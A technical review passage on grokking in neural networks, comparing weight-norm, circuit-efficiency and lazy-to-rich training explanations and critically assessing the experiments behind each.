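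$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\gamma}$$

Liu and colleagues write the delay as $t=\ln(w_0/w_c)/\gamma$, counting $1/\eta$ steps as one unit of time. For AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a starting norm twice the good norm, the delay is about 700 steps at a weight decay of 1 and about 69,000 at 0.01. Starting at four times the good norm only doubles these figures, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting norm. With no weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay.

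A network that starts below $w_c$ should generalize quickly, because it has to enter the good range to fit the training data. Standard starting weights are usually no larger than $w_c$, and Liu and colleagues say this is why engineers rarely see grokking.

### Four tasks with enlarged weights

The team first trained a small "student" network on 100 examples to imitate a randomly weighted "teacher" network of the same shape. They multiplied the student's standard starting weights by a factor, the initialization scale. The reduced test loss was lowest at a scale of about 1. Students that started at a scale of 0.5 generalized quickly at every weight decay. Students that started at a scale of 2 did not generalize without weight decay, but they generalized late with a weight decay of 0.03 and sooner with a weight decay of 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while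 the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

Networks normally don't grok on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues cut it to 1,000 images and enlarged the starting weights of a three-layer network. The network fitted the images quickly, but test accuracy improved much later. With the starting weights scaled up by a factor of 9, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay for values between 0.1 and 1. At lower weight decay, the network generalized sooner than this relationship predicts.

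These runs used squared-error loss. After a reviewer suggested that the result depended on this choice, the team repeated the experiment with cross-entropy and found a much wider Goldilocks zone. To get grokking, they had to raise the initialization scale to 100 and cut the data to 200 images. Test accuracy climbed early to 30 to 40%, stayed there for a long time and finally rose to about 75%. They still call this grokking, although the network had learned a good deal before the plateau.

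For text, they trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb dataset. With 1,000 reviews, a scale of 6 and a weight decay of 1, the network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. A network with standard weights generalized early, but it also had no weight decay, so the scale was not the only difference between the two runs. With the full dataset, the training and test loss curves were similar, so there was no gap between them to cause a delay.

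The last task was to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons, using the QM9 database of small molecules. With 200 training molecules and a scale of 3, test loss didn't drop sharply until around step 10,000. At standard scale there was no such delay. Neither run used weight decay, so the formula predicts an infinite delay for the network with larger initial weights. Liu and colleagues infer that something else in training regularized the network, but they don't identify it.

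### Why arithmetic groks at ordinary scale

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are mostly weaker than on arithmetic, and that enlarging the weights is somewhat artificial. Enlarged weights also don't explain why networks with standard starting weights grok modular addition.

They argue that tasks differ in how much they depend on the network's representation, meaning how it encodes its inputs. A better representation might raise test accuracy from 95% to 100% on MNIST, but on modular addition it raises it from chance to 100%. The rest of the network has to learn on the order of $p^2$ separate cases if the embedding of $p$ numbers is random, but only about $p$ if it is orderly. The good norm is therefore larger for a bad representation than for a good one, so weights that suit the random embedding at the start are too large for the orderly embedding the network needs later.

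To check this on MNIST, they gradually blended each image into a uniform one whose brightness encoded the digit. Training and test loss barely changed, so the raw pixels were already a nearly adequate representation. In a toy addition task, similar blending between random and orderly embeddings changed the test loss greatly but the training loss only slightly.

They also retrained Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Its weight norm rose while it memorized, peaked during overfitting, and ended below its starting value once it generalized. When they started the weights at 0.8 times the usual scale and held the norm fixed at that level, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so grokking nearly disappeared. This is their most direct evidence that the norm matters on arithmetic, because they controlled the norm instead of only measuring it.

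### Testing the formula

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{mem}}$ stands for the weights when the network has memorized the training data, $\theta_{\text{post}}$ for the weights after grokking, and $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ for the rate at which the norm shrinks. The law is essentially the *Omnigrok* formula, with the norm at memorization in place of the starting norm. The team derived upper and lower bounds on the delay, assuming among other things that the network is approximately linear near the memorized solution. They tested the law in 293 runs, 258 of which trained one-layer transformers on modular addition.

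They report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays across seven moduli. The averages for three of them show how close the predictions came:

| Modulus | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm after grokking | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

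The predicted delay has the right order of magnitude and falls when the measured delay falls. But from the first row to the last, the measured delay shrinks by a factor of 3.6, while the predicted delay shrinks by a factor of only 1.7.

The other tests gave similar results. All 40 runs with a weight decay between 0.1 and 1 grokked, but reducing weight decay tenfold made grokking take only about six times as long. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, increased the average delay by a factor of about 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. The delay was 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about 20% larger.

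The law also has limits. At a weight decay of 5, no run grokked, because the weights never became large enough for the mechanism to start. At 0.01 and below, no run grokked within 15,000 steps, but this is little evidence for or against the law, since a weight decay of 0.01 alone would shrink the weights by only 14% in that time.

Truong and colleagues also say that AdamW shrinks the norm faster than weight decay alone, but their figures show it shrinking more slowly. They compared the 0.14% fall per step in the squared norm with the nominal decay rate of 0.1%. Taking 0.1% off every weight takes about 0.2% off the squared norm, so the measured fall was smaller than weight decay alone would produce, presumably because the training gradient offset part of the decay.

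When memorization ends, their method can estimate the delay before generalization, with an average error of 34.6% over 60 runs. The estimate is far from exact, but it is useful for deciding how long to keep a run going.

They also claim to prove that a network trained with weight decay can grok only if its weight norm is lower after it generalizes than when it memorizes the training data. In support, they trained 15 networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The norm rose in these runs, and generalization was not delayed.

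### Grokking while the norm rises

Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, produced a counterexample on MNIST. He kept *Omnigrok*'s set-up, with 1,000 images and a scale of 8, but subtracted a small multiple of the squared norm from the loss, so that training rewarded larger weights:

$$L'=L-\delta\sum_i w_i^2,\qquad \delta=2\times10^{-10}$$

The multiple is tiny, but Adam enlarges small gradients, so the multiple can outweigh weight decay once the training gradient has almost vanished. The norm rose to several hundred, compared with less than 100 in the ordinary run, and the network still grokked. Golechha concludes that a falling norm is not the cause of grokking.

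The experiment shows that test accuracy can improve late while the norm rises, but it is less clear that the network left the Goldilocks zone. Golechha writes that the loss was cross-entropy, while his table of settings lists squared error. The discrepancy matters because Liu and colleagues found the zone to be much wider with cross-entropy. He also found the value of $\delta$ by hand, on one dataset. Still, the result exposes a gap in the L-and-U account, because the reduced test loss describes only one set of weights at each norm. A high value doesn't rule out other weights of the same norm that generalize well.

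Experiments with regularizers other than weight decay pose a broader challenge. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 with three penalties: the usual squared norm; the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions with many zeros; and the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices built from a few simple patterns. The networks grokked with all three, and weaker penalties meant longer delays. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even though the network generalized.

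The true solution to a problem can have a larger norm than a wrong one. Suppose two unknown numbers satisfy $x_1+2x_2=2$ and the true solution is $(0,1)$, which has a Euclidean norm of 1. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is $(0.4,0.8)$, with a norm of 0.89, so weight decay leads to the wrong answer. An $\ell_1$ penalty leads to the right answer because it favors the smaller sum of absolute values, which is 1 for the true solution and 1.2 for the wrong one.

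Notsawo and colleagues ran a larger version with 30 measurements and 100 unknowns, only five of them non-zero. With a weak $\ell_1$ penalty, the training error fell quickly and the error in the recovered numbers fell much later. With large starting values and weight decay alone, the error in the recovered numbers also dropped abruptly, but the numbers were never correct. The researchers call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase from earlier work on linear models. This result contradicts the idea that large initial weights and weight decay are enough for grokking.

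The two-stage account still holds despite these objections. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives it for weight decay of strength $\lambda$. The weights first settle where the unregularized loss has no gradient, then drift towards smaller norms over a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. Notsawo and colleagues prove a similar result for a general penalty, with a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty's strength. The network generalizes late if the solution that the penalty favours generalizes. For modular addition, a penalty that favours a small weight norm meets this condition.

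### Cause or correlate

Even where the norm falls, its fall may not be what makes the network generalize. Smaller weights might lead the network to the rule, or finding the rule might allow weight decay to shrink the weights without harming accuracy. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point to another quantity that changes with the norm, the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|\theta\|$. Adam's steps are about the same size whether the weights are large or small, so each step changes large weights by a smaller proportion. Large weights also tend to keep a network close to a linear model on fixed features, which is the basis of a separate explanation of grokking.

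To separate the two effects, the team trained a transformer on 20% of the sums modulo 117 for a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the norm change freely in one set of runs and regularly rescaled the weights to keep it roughly constant in the other. The networks with a constant norm generalized quickly and reliably, so the norm did not have to fall. The networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do as well, and the learning rate affected them more than weight decay did.

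This suggests another interpretation of *Omnigrok*'s constant-norm experiment. Holding the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value kept the weights small, but it also stopped them from growing during memorization and so kept the effective learning rate from falling. We can't separate these two effects using the original experiment.

Keeping the norm constant is not a general remedy either. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, the networks with a constant norm failed to generalize at all. Layer normalization made the inputs to attention much larger, which made attention harder to train, and these networks could not shrink their weights to compensate. They generalized once the team applied weight decay to layer normalization's scale settings. One of *Omnigrok*'s authors had similar doubts, writing in the comments on the LessWrong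 post *Paper summary Omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data* that just fixing the norm "sounds too simple to be true for all tasks".

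## Shrinking the training set after grokking: the circuit-efficiency explanation

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats a grokking network as a mixture of a memorizing circuit, which stores answers, and a generalizing circuit, which carries out the rule. The network's total weight norm does not show how much goes into each circuit, so the theory compares how much norm each one needs for the same result. This led the Google DeepMind team to a new prediction, that a network that has learned the rule should lose it again if training continues on a small enough part of the data. Their experiments confirmed this.

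### Large logits from small weights

After training accuracy reaches 100%, larger logits still lower the training loss, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Training settles where these two effects balance.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Suppose two circuits both make the correct answer's logit 10 higher than the others, but the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 and the generalizing circuit needs only 20. The penalty from weight decay grows with the square of the norm, so it is 900 for the memorizing circuit and 400 for the generalizing one. The network can reduce the penalty without increasing its training loss by shifting weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, which raises test accuracy as a side effect.

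According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are enough for grokking: the task has both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. The network therefore memorizes first, then switches to the generalizing circuit because it is more efficient. Nanda and colleagues had already suggested that the switch happens because the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights, and Varma and colleagues turned this idea into a quantity they could measure.

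### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that the ingredients suffice, the team replaced the network with two fixed lookup tables. The rule table gives a logit of 1 to the correct answer for every input. The memorizing table does the same for training inputs, but for each test input it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. Training can change only the weights $w_G$ and $w_M$ that multiply the two tables. On a training input, the correct answer gets a logit of $w_G+w_M$, so either table alone can produce it. On a test input, the correct answer gets $w_G$ and a wrong one gets $w_M$, so the model is right only if $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$.

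Each table has a norm $P$ when its weight is 1. At weight $w$ the norm is $w^{1/\kappa}P$, with $\kappa=1.2$. The formula is based on a network with $\kappa$ layers, where multiplying all the network's weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^\kappa$.

To control the speed of learning, the team made each weight a product of two factors. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows the growth of the product. One factor starts at zero for both tables. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the rule table, so the memorizing table's weight at first grows 40,000 times as fast as the rule table's.

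| Setting | Cost of rule | Cost of memorizing | Starting factor for rule | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Falls late |
| Rule less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Equal learning speeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | Falls with the training loss |

With all three ingredients, the rule's weight starts to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaces the memorizing table's weight, and the total norm falls. If the rule is less efficient than memorizing, the switch never happens. If the model learns both at the same speed, there is no delay.

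The team also proved how weight is divided between the two tables when the loss is at its minimum. For $\kappa$ below 2, each table's weight is proportional to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, which is $P^{-3}$ here. A table with half the $P$ of the other therefore gets eight times the weight, and the memorizing table keeps a small share. For $\kappa$ of 2 or more, the table with the smaller $P$ gets all the weight.

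The simulation shows that the argument is consistent. It cannot show that real networks contain two such circuits, because the team built them in.

### The critical dataset size

To explain why the rule should need less norm than memorizing, Varma and colleagues consider adding training examples one at a time. A network that fits the larger dataset also fits the smaller one. If it needed less norm to produce the same logits than the network trained on the smaller dataset, it would have been the better solution for that dataset too, and training should already have found it. Efficiency can therefore stay the same or fall as the dataset grows, but on average it should not rise.

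A circuit that carries out the rule already gives the right answer for a new training example, so it needs no more norm. A memorizing circuit has to store the answer, so the norm it needs grows with nearly every example added.

With only a handful of examples, the memorizing circuit should need less norm than the generalizing circuit to produce the same logits. The two therefore need equal norm at some larger dataset size, called the critical dataset size. The network should grok well above this size and keep memorizing well below it. The strength of weight decay should not change this size, because weight decay penalizes both circuits' norms in the same way.

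The theory gives a reason for the minimum training-set size that Power and colleagues observed, though the critical size is smaller than that minimum. Grokking takes so long near the critical size that people had seen it only on considerably larger datasets.

### Four predictions

The team tested the theory on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, much like the one that Nanda and colleagues took apart.

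They first tested how the parameter norm needed to produce a given logit depends on the size of the dataset, which required networks containing only one of the circuits. To get networks that memorized, they trained on random labels, which have no rule to learn. To get networks that used the rule, they trained on large datasets and kept only those in which the waves of the known algorithm supplied more than 95% of the logits' norm. They varied weight decay to get networks with different parameter norms. As predicted, the norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the networks that used the rule. However, results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

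The next two predictions concern ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked returns to poor test accuracy after further training on a smaller dataset. Varma and colleagues first trained networks on the whole addition table, which taught the networks the rule, and then trained them further on a subset. One set of runs used subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3 to 12% of the table. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

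Ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on new material, because here the team only removed examples. The theory also predicts that final test accuracy should drop sharply around the critical subset size, and that the location of the drop should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Both predictions held for addition, where the accuracy curves for different weight decays nearly overlapped. The team found ungrokking in nine other modular and permutation tasks too, mostly with the same independence from weight decay.

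The independence from weight decay is the more informative result, because a theory based only on the total norm does not obviously explain why stronger weight decay doesn't make a network forget more.

The last prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows semi-grokking but does not require it, because one circuit might instead take over completely, as in the simulation with a large $\kappa$. The team trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%. The team suspects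 that training had found a more efficient version of the rule that took longer to learn.

Six runs out of 200 is weak support, especially for an outcome that the theory only permits. Ungrokking is much stronger evidence, because the team predicted it in advance and it is hard to explain if generalization is just the natural end of long training.

The experiments also show that no single critical size exists. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. These networks also ended with a lower training loss on the same data, so training from random weights did not reach the best available solution. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network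 learns.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suggest, without having tested the idea, that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits and that weight decay may add to the effect.

The theory also doesn't explain why networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize, although the delay depends on it. In the comments on *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, one of the paper's authors applies the theory to *Omnigrok*. For handwritten digits, the author writes, an efficient generalizing circuit presumably exists already, and enlarging the starting weights slows down learning it, for unknown reasons. A commenter points out that larger weights lower Adam's effective learning rate, but that should slow memorizing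 as well.

The same author says the team's attempts to make quantitative predictions failed. They had expected norm and logits to follow a power law, as in the simulation, but nearly all their measurements contradicted this. One possible reason is that networks trained on random labels differ from the memorizing circuit inside a network that is about to grok.

In the author's view, rival theories mostly make no prediction about these experiments. One exception is the idea that grokking is the late discovery of a good representation. It suggests that ungrokking is unlikely, because the network has already found the representation. Another idea is that the weights wander at random until they reach a generalizing solution. If they could also wander out again, grokked networks should lose the rule even when the training data stays the same. This did not happen in the team's runs, although it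 can happen in other settings.

### A few neurons take over

If a network shifts its norm from one circuit to another, the shift should be visible in its neurons. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) looked for this shift in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. They trained networks with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples of sparse parity, in which only three of the 40 inputs affected the answer.

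At each point in training, the team removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, stopping just before any prediction changed. The number left shows how many neurons the network uses. This number fell by orders of magnitude when the network generalized. In five runs, the final networks used 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

The team then traced these neurons back through training. Their average norm matched that of the other neurons until shortly before the transition, when it grew rapidly while the others' decayed. So the weights that matter can grow even as weight decay shrinks most of the rest, and the network's total norm would not reveal this.

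Eight neurons are enough to compute the parity of three inputs if each recognizes one of the $2^3=8$ possible combinations. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with six, and suggest that their networks use one of these two schemes. Their only evidence for this is that the neuron counts match. They also did not intervene on the neurons' growth, so it is plausible but not established that this growth causes generalization.

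Merrill and colleagues found that a network can learn part of a task's structure while it still seems to be only memorizing. They trained transformers on addition and division. Before grokking, the addition networks already did better than chance on unseen pairs. Their accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set, such as 5 + 3 when the network had seen 3 + 5. Division has no such symmetry, and accuracy there stayed near zero. This complicates a theory with only two kinds of circuit, and Varma and colleagues themselves say that their explanation requires there to be nothing in between.

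### False labels keep both circuits alive

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, found a way to keep both circuits in one network and separate them. They trained Gromov's network, whose neurons square their inputs, to add modulo 97 on half of the table, and replaced 35% of the training labels with random answers. The network can fit these roughly 1,650 false answers only by memorizing them, because they don't follow the rule.

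Without weight decay, the network reproduced nearly all the false answers and was also close to 100% accurate on the test pairs.

The team sorted its 500 neurons by how periodic their weights were. They rewrote each neuron's weights as waves with strengths $\tilde u_f$ and computed the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_f |\tilde u_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f |\tilde u_f|^2\right)^2}$$

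The ratio is 1 if all the strength is in one wave and $1/97$ if it is spread evenly. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the false labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they started with the most periodic, test accuracy fell but the network still reproduced the false labels. These removals are better evidence of two separate circuits than a change in norms, because each one damages one ability and spares the other.

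With strong weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic, and the network gave the true answer even for training pairs with false labels. It first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets, then dropped to about 65% on the training set, the share of labels that were true. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their contribution.

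The strength of weight decay mattered a great deal in these runs but made no difference in ungrokking. The efficiency theory is consistent with both results. In ungrokking, both circuits fit the training data, so training only has to favor the more efficient one. With false labels, the rule does not fit all the data, so training has to balance training loss against weight norm, and weight decay determines how much the norm counts.

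### How large a model must be to grok

The simulation used hand-picked speeds for memorizing and generalizing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures the two speeds separately in two-layer transformers of many sizes and tests whether they predict which models grok. Memorization time is the number of epochs a model needs to fit random data containing as much information as the training set. Generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% validation accuracy on modular division when trained on half of the table.

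A model with too few parameters learns neither the training data nor the rule. Transformers well above the size needed to store the training data still generalized without a delay, although one would expect grokking to start once a model reaches that size. The training data was half of the division table modulo 113, or about 43,000 bits. The transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so storing it should take about 55,000 parameters.

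Speed explains this better than capacity. Larger models memorize much faster, because the data fills a smaller fraction $f$ of their capacity. They also generalize faster, but the gain is smaller over most of the range. The paper fits these formulas to ten primes $p$ from 97 to 139, with $P$ now standing for the number of parameters:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 2.94\,e^{15.5f},\qquad T_{\text{gen}}\approx 8.02\times10^{8}\,p^{-0.452}P^{-1.11}$$

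For division modulo 113, a model with 200,000 parameters would need an estimated 210 epochs to memorize and 120 to generalize, so it should find the rule first. A model with 400,000 parameters would need an estimated 25 epochs to memorize and 57 to generalize, so it should memorize first and grok later.

The model size at which the two measured times cross correlates closely with the size at which all ten runs show a delay (rank correlation 0.988 across the ten primes). But grokking typically starts in models about 32% smaller than the crossing point, and this gap varies with the training settings, so each set-up needs its own calibration.

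The formulas also predict that consistent grokking disappears when the prime is large enough. Memorization time cannot fall below about three epochs, while generalization time keeps falling as models grow, so very large models should again generalize before they memorize. This limits grokking to a middle range of model sizes. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorize, so the range should shrink and vanish at a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). The range did shrink in the experiments, but five cases of consistent grokking appeared beyond the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no tested model size grokked in all ten runs. Some delay still occurred in 30 of the 190 runs at 199, so the limit applies only to consistent grokking.

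These results use a generous definition of grokking that counts any delay of at least one epoch, and near the starting size the shortest delays were often only a few epochs. The study therefore locates the point at which memorization begins to precede generalization, rather than the long plateau of the original experiments. Its measure of generalization time is also imperfect, because models may be memorizing while they learn the rule.

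### When more data slows learning down

In the efficiency theory, more data always favours the rule. This claim is about where training ends up, not how quickly it gets there, so it is compatible with the finding in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (Lee and No, 2026) that, on one task, transformers learn fastest from a medium-sized dataset.

The task comes from the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which compares DNA sequences. Given two five-letter strings, the model must fill in a 6 × 6 table of scores, in which each inner entry depends on its neighbours and on whether two letters match. An answer counts only if the whole table is right. So and colleagues trained on between 200 and 100,000 examples for up to 50,000 steps. They define "critical dataset size" as the smallest dataset from which a model reaches a chosen accuracy within this limit. This differs from Varma and colleagues'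 point of equal efficiency. Above that size, more data at first sped up generalization and then slowed it down. On three-digit multiplication, more data sped up generalization until the gains levelled off, without a comparable slowdown.

To measure memorization within the same run, the team attached four random bits to each table, which the model could only memorize. With large datasets, the model learned the long tables before it learned the four bits. Varma and colleagues found that memorizing more examples requires a larger parameter norm, and in this experiment it also took more training steps. Validation accuracy began to rise while the model was still memorizing, so a model can start learning the rule before memorization is complete.

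The team used a simpler task to look for the cause of the slowdown: a row of 20 cells containing zeros and ones. Under Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If zeros and ones are equally likely, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. But if 14 of the 20 cells are 1, a cell with a 0 on its left becomes 1 about 74% of the time, and a cell with a 1 on its left only about 32% of the time. A model can learn this partial pattern first and build on it. Small random datasets contain weak patterns of this kind by chance, which fade as the dataset grows.

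Two experiments by So and colleagues support this explanation. Models trained on rows with 13 to 15 ones learned Rule 90 in far fewer steps when the dataset was large, even though the team tested them on ordinary random rows. When the team rearranged a dataset of 2,000 examples to remove the chance patterns from the first step, models took longer on average to fit it. This second experiment measured only how quickly models fit the training data, and the rearrangement also changed other properties of the rows. The team did not measure such patterns in the DNA task, and they cannot yet predict which tasks will have a best dataset size or what it will be.

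## Polynomial regression: from fixed features to learned features

The circuit-efficiency theory does not explain why networks learn the rule more slowly than they memorize. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network can fit its training data with the features its random starting weights provide, but generalizes only after it has changed those features, which takes longer. Their main example is a small network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent, without weight decay.

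### Lazy and rich training

If training moves a network's weights only slightly from their starting values $w_0$, the output for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. In this approximation, the gradients act as fixed features of the input, and training only changes how the network combines them. The network is in the lazy regime while the approximation holds. In the rich regime, the gradients change during training, which is called feature learning.

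Large starting weights keep a network lazy. Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and outputs $w^2x$, and training has to raise the output at $x=1$ by 1. If $w$ starts at 10, it only needs to reach about 10.05, and the gradient, $2w$, grows by 0.5%. If $w$ starts at 1, it has to reach about 1.41, and the gradient grows by 41%. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant also keeps the network lazy, because the weights then need to change less.

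The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients at two inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It also determines which patterns a lazy network learns quickly and which slowly. Each pattern has a number called its eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. A kernel is well aligned with a task if the correct answers mostly follow patterns with large eigenvalues.

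### Learning a quadratic function

In Kumar and colleagues' task, each input $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers, and the answer depends on only one direction $\beta$ in the input space:

$$y=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

The network has $N$ hidden neurons, and training changes only their incoming weights $w_i$:

$$f(x)=\frac{s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\right),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x$$

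Here $s$ is the output scale, and $\epsilon$ controls how well the initial kernel suits a quadratic task. In a wide network, the initial kernel has an eigenvalue of $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text has $\epsilon$, but its derivation gives $\epsilon^2$.) With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the lazy network learns linear functions 200 times as fast as these quadratic ones.

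Linear functions don't help on new inputs, because the target function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, while a linear function changes sign. A linear function can still reduce the error on a limited training set, so the network learns one first and its test loss rises.

To follow what happens next, the team tracked the average of the neurons' weights, $\bar w$, and the average of their products, $M=\frac1N\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$. The network's output depends only on these two quantities:

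$$f(x)=s\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{s\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top Mx$$

The test loss is zero when $\bar w=0$, which means the linear parts cancel, and $M=\beta\beta^\top/(s\epsilon)$, which means every neuron's weights lie along $\beta$. In one run, the linear part grew first. The weights began to turn towards $\beta$ after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the linear part shrank, and the test loss finally fell.

### Three conditions for a delay

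Kumar and colleagues expect generalization to be delayed when the initial kernel is poorly aligned with the task, the dataset is neither too small nor too large, and the network starts training in the lazy regime.

They tested alignment by changing $\epsilon$. Smaller values gave longer delays but a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features. In another test, they used random inputs and took the labels from the initial kernel's patterns, ranked from fastest to slowest to learn. The network generalized immediately on the first pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

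Grokking occurs in a middle range of dataset sizes because learned features need less data than fixed ones. To learn a quadratic function, a network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples with fixed features, but only on the order of $D$ if it learns features. In the team's runs, 50 examples were too few to generalize. With 120 the network grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

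The output scale $s$ controls how lazy the network is. The team subtracted the network's starting output and divided the learning rate by $s^2$ so that changing $s$ would not change the initial speed of training. Larger values of $s$ lengthened the delay, and small ones removed it. As $s$ grows without limit, the network never leaves the lazy regime and its test loss stays high.

The same adjustment worked on harder tasks. On MNIST, where *Omnigrok* had produced grokking by enlarging the starting weights, the team left those weights unchanged and reduced $s$ to 0.0001, which removed the delay. On Nanda and colleagues' transformer, setting $s=0.15$ nearly removed it. Raising weight decay had the opposite effect to raising $s$. With $s=0.5$, raising the transformer's weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $s$ to 1.4 brought it back.

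### Why weight norm is not the only cause

The weight norm rose while the polynomial network grokked, and it also rose when Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 without weight decay. The weight-norm formula predicts an infinite delay in both cases. But the addition example is a mild case of grokking. In one such run, the network reached perfect training accuracy by epoch 2,000 and generalized around epoch 3,000 to 4,000. The team also trained on 90% of the addition table, which leaves only about 53 pairs for testing.

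Kumar and colleagues think that large starting weights cause grokking by making the network lazy. If this is right, increasing the output scale should have a similar effect to increasing the starting weights. In their two-layer network, the amount of feature learning depended on the output scale multiplied by the square of the starting weight scale, so tripling the starting weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by nine.

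*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to doubt that the norm matters by itself. Many networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a positive $c$ multiplies every output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. This doesn't change which answer has the highest logit, so such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. If networks generalize better at some norms, the reason must be how training proceeds.

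Kumar and colleagues also present their runs as counterexamples to the circuit-efficiency theory, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. The theory assumes cross-entropy loss and weight decay, while the runs used squared error and no weight decay. The runs show that grokking can happen outside the theory's conditions, but they don't test whether the theory is right within them.

### How long the lazy phase lasts

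Lyu and colleagues calculated how long the delay lasts for homogeneous networks. Their networks start at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed set of weights and $\alpha$ is a large initialization scale, and train with a small weight decay $\lambda$. The networks initially output zero.

While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks them, so after time $t$

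$$\theta(t)\approx\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta$$

Earlier analyses of the lazy regime assumed that the weights barely move. Here their length falls a great deal, but their direction hardly changes, and for a homogeneous network that is enough to keep the features fixed. This lasts until the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is no longer large, at about

$$t\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

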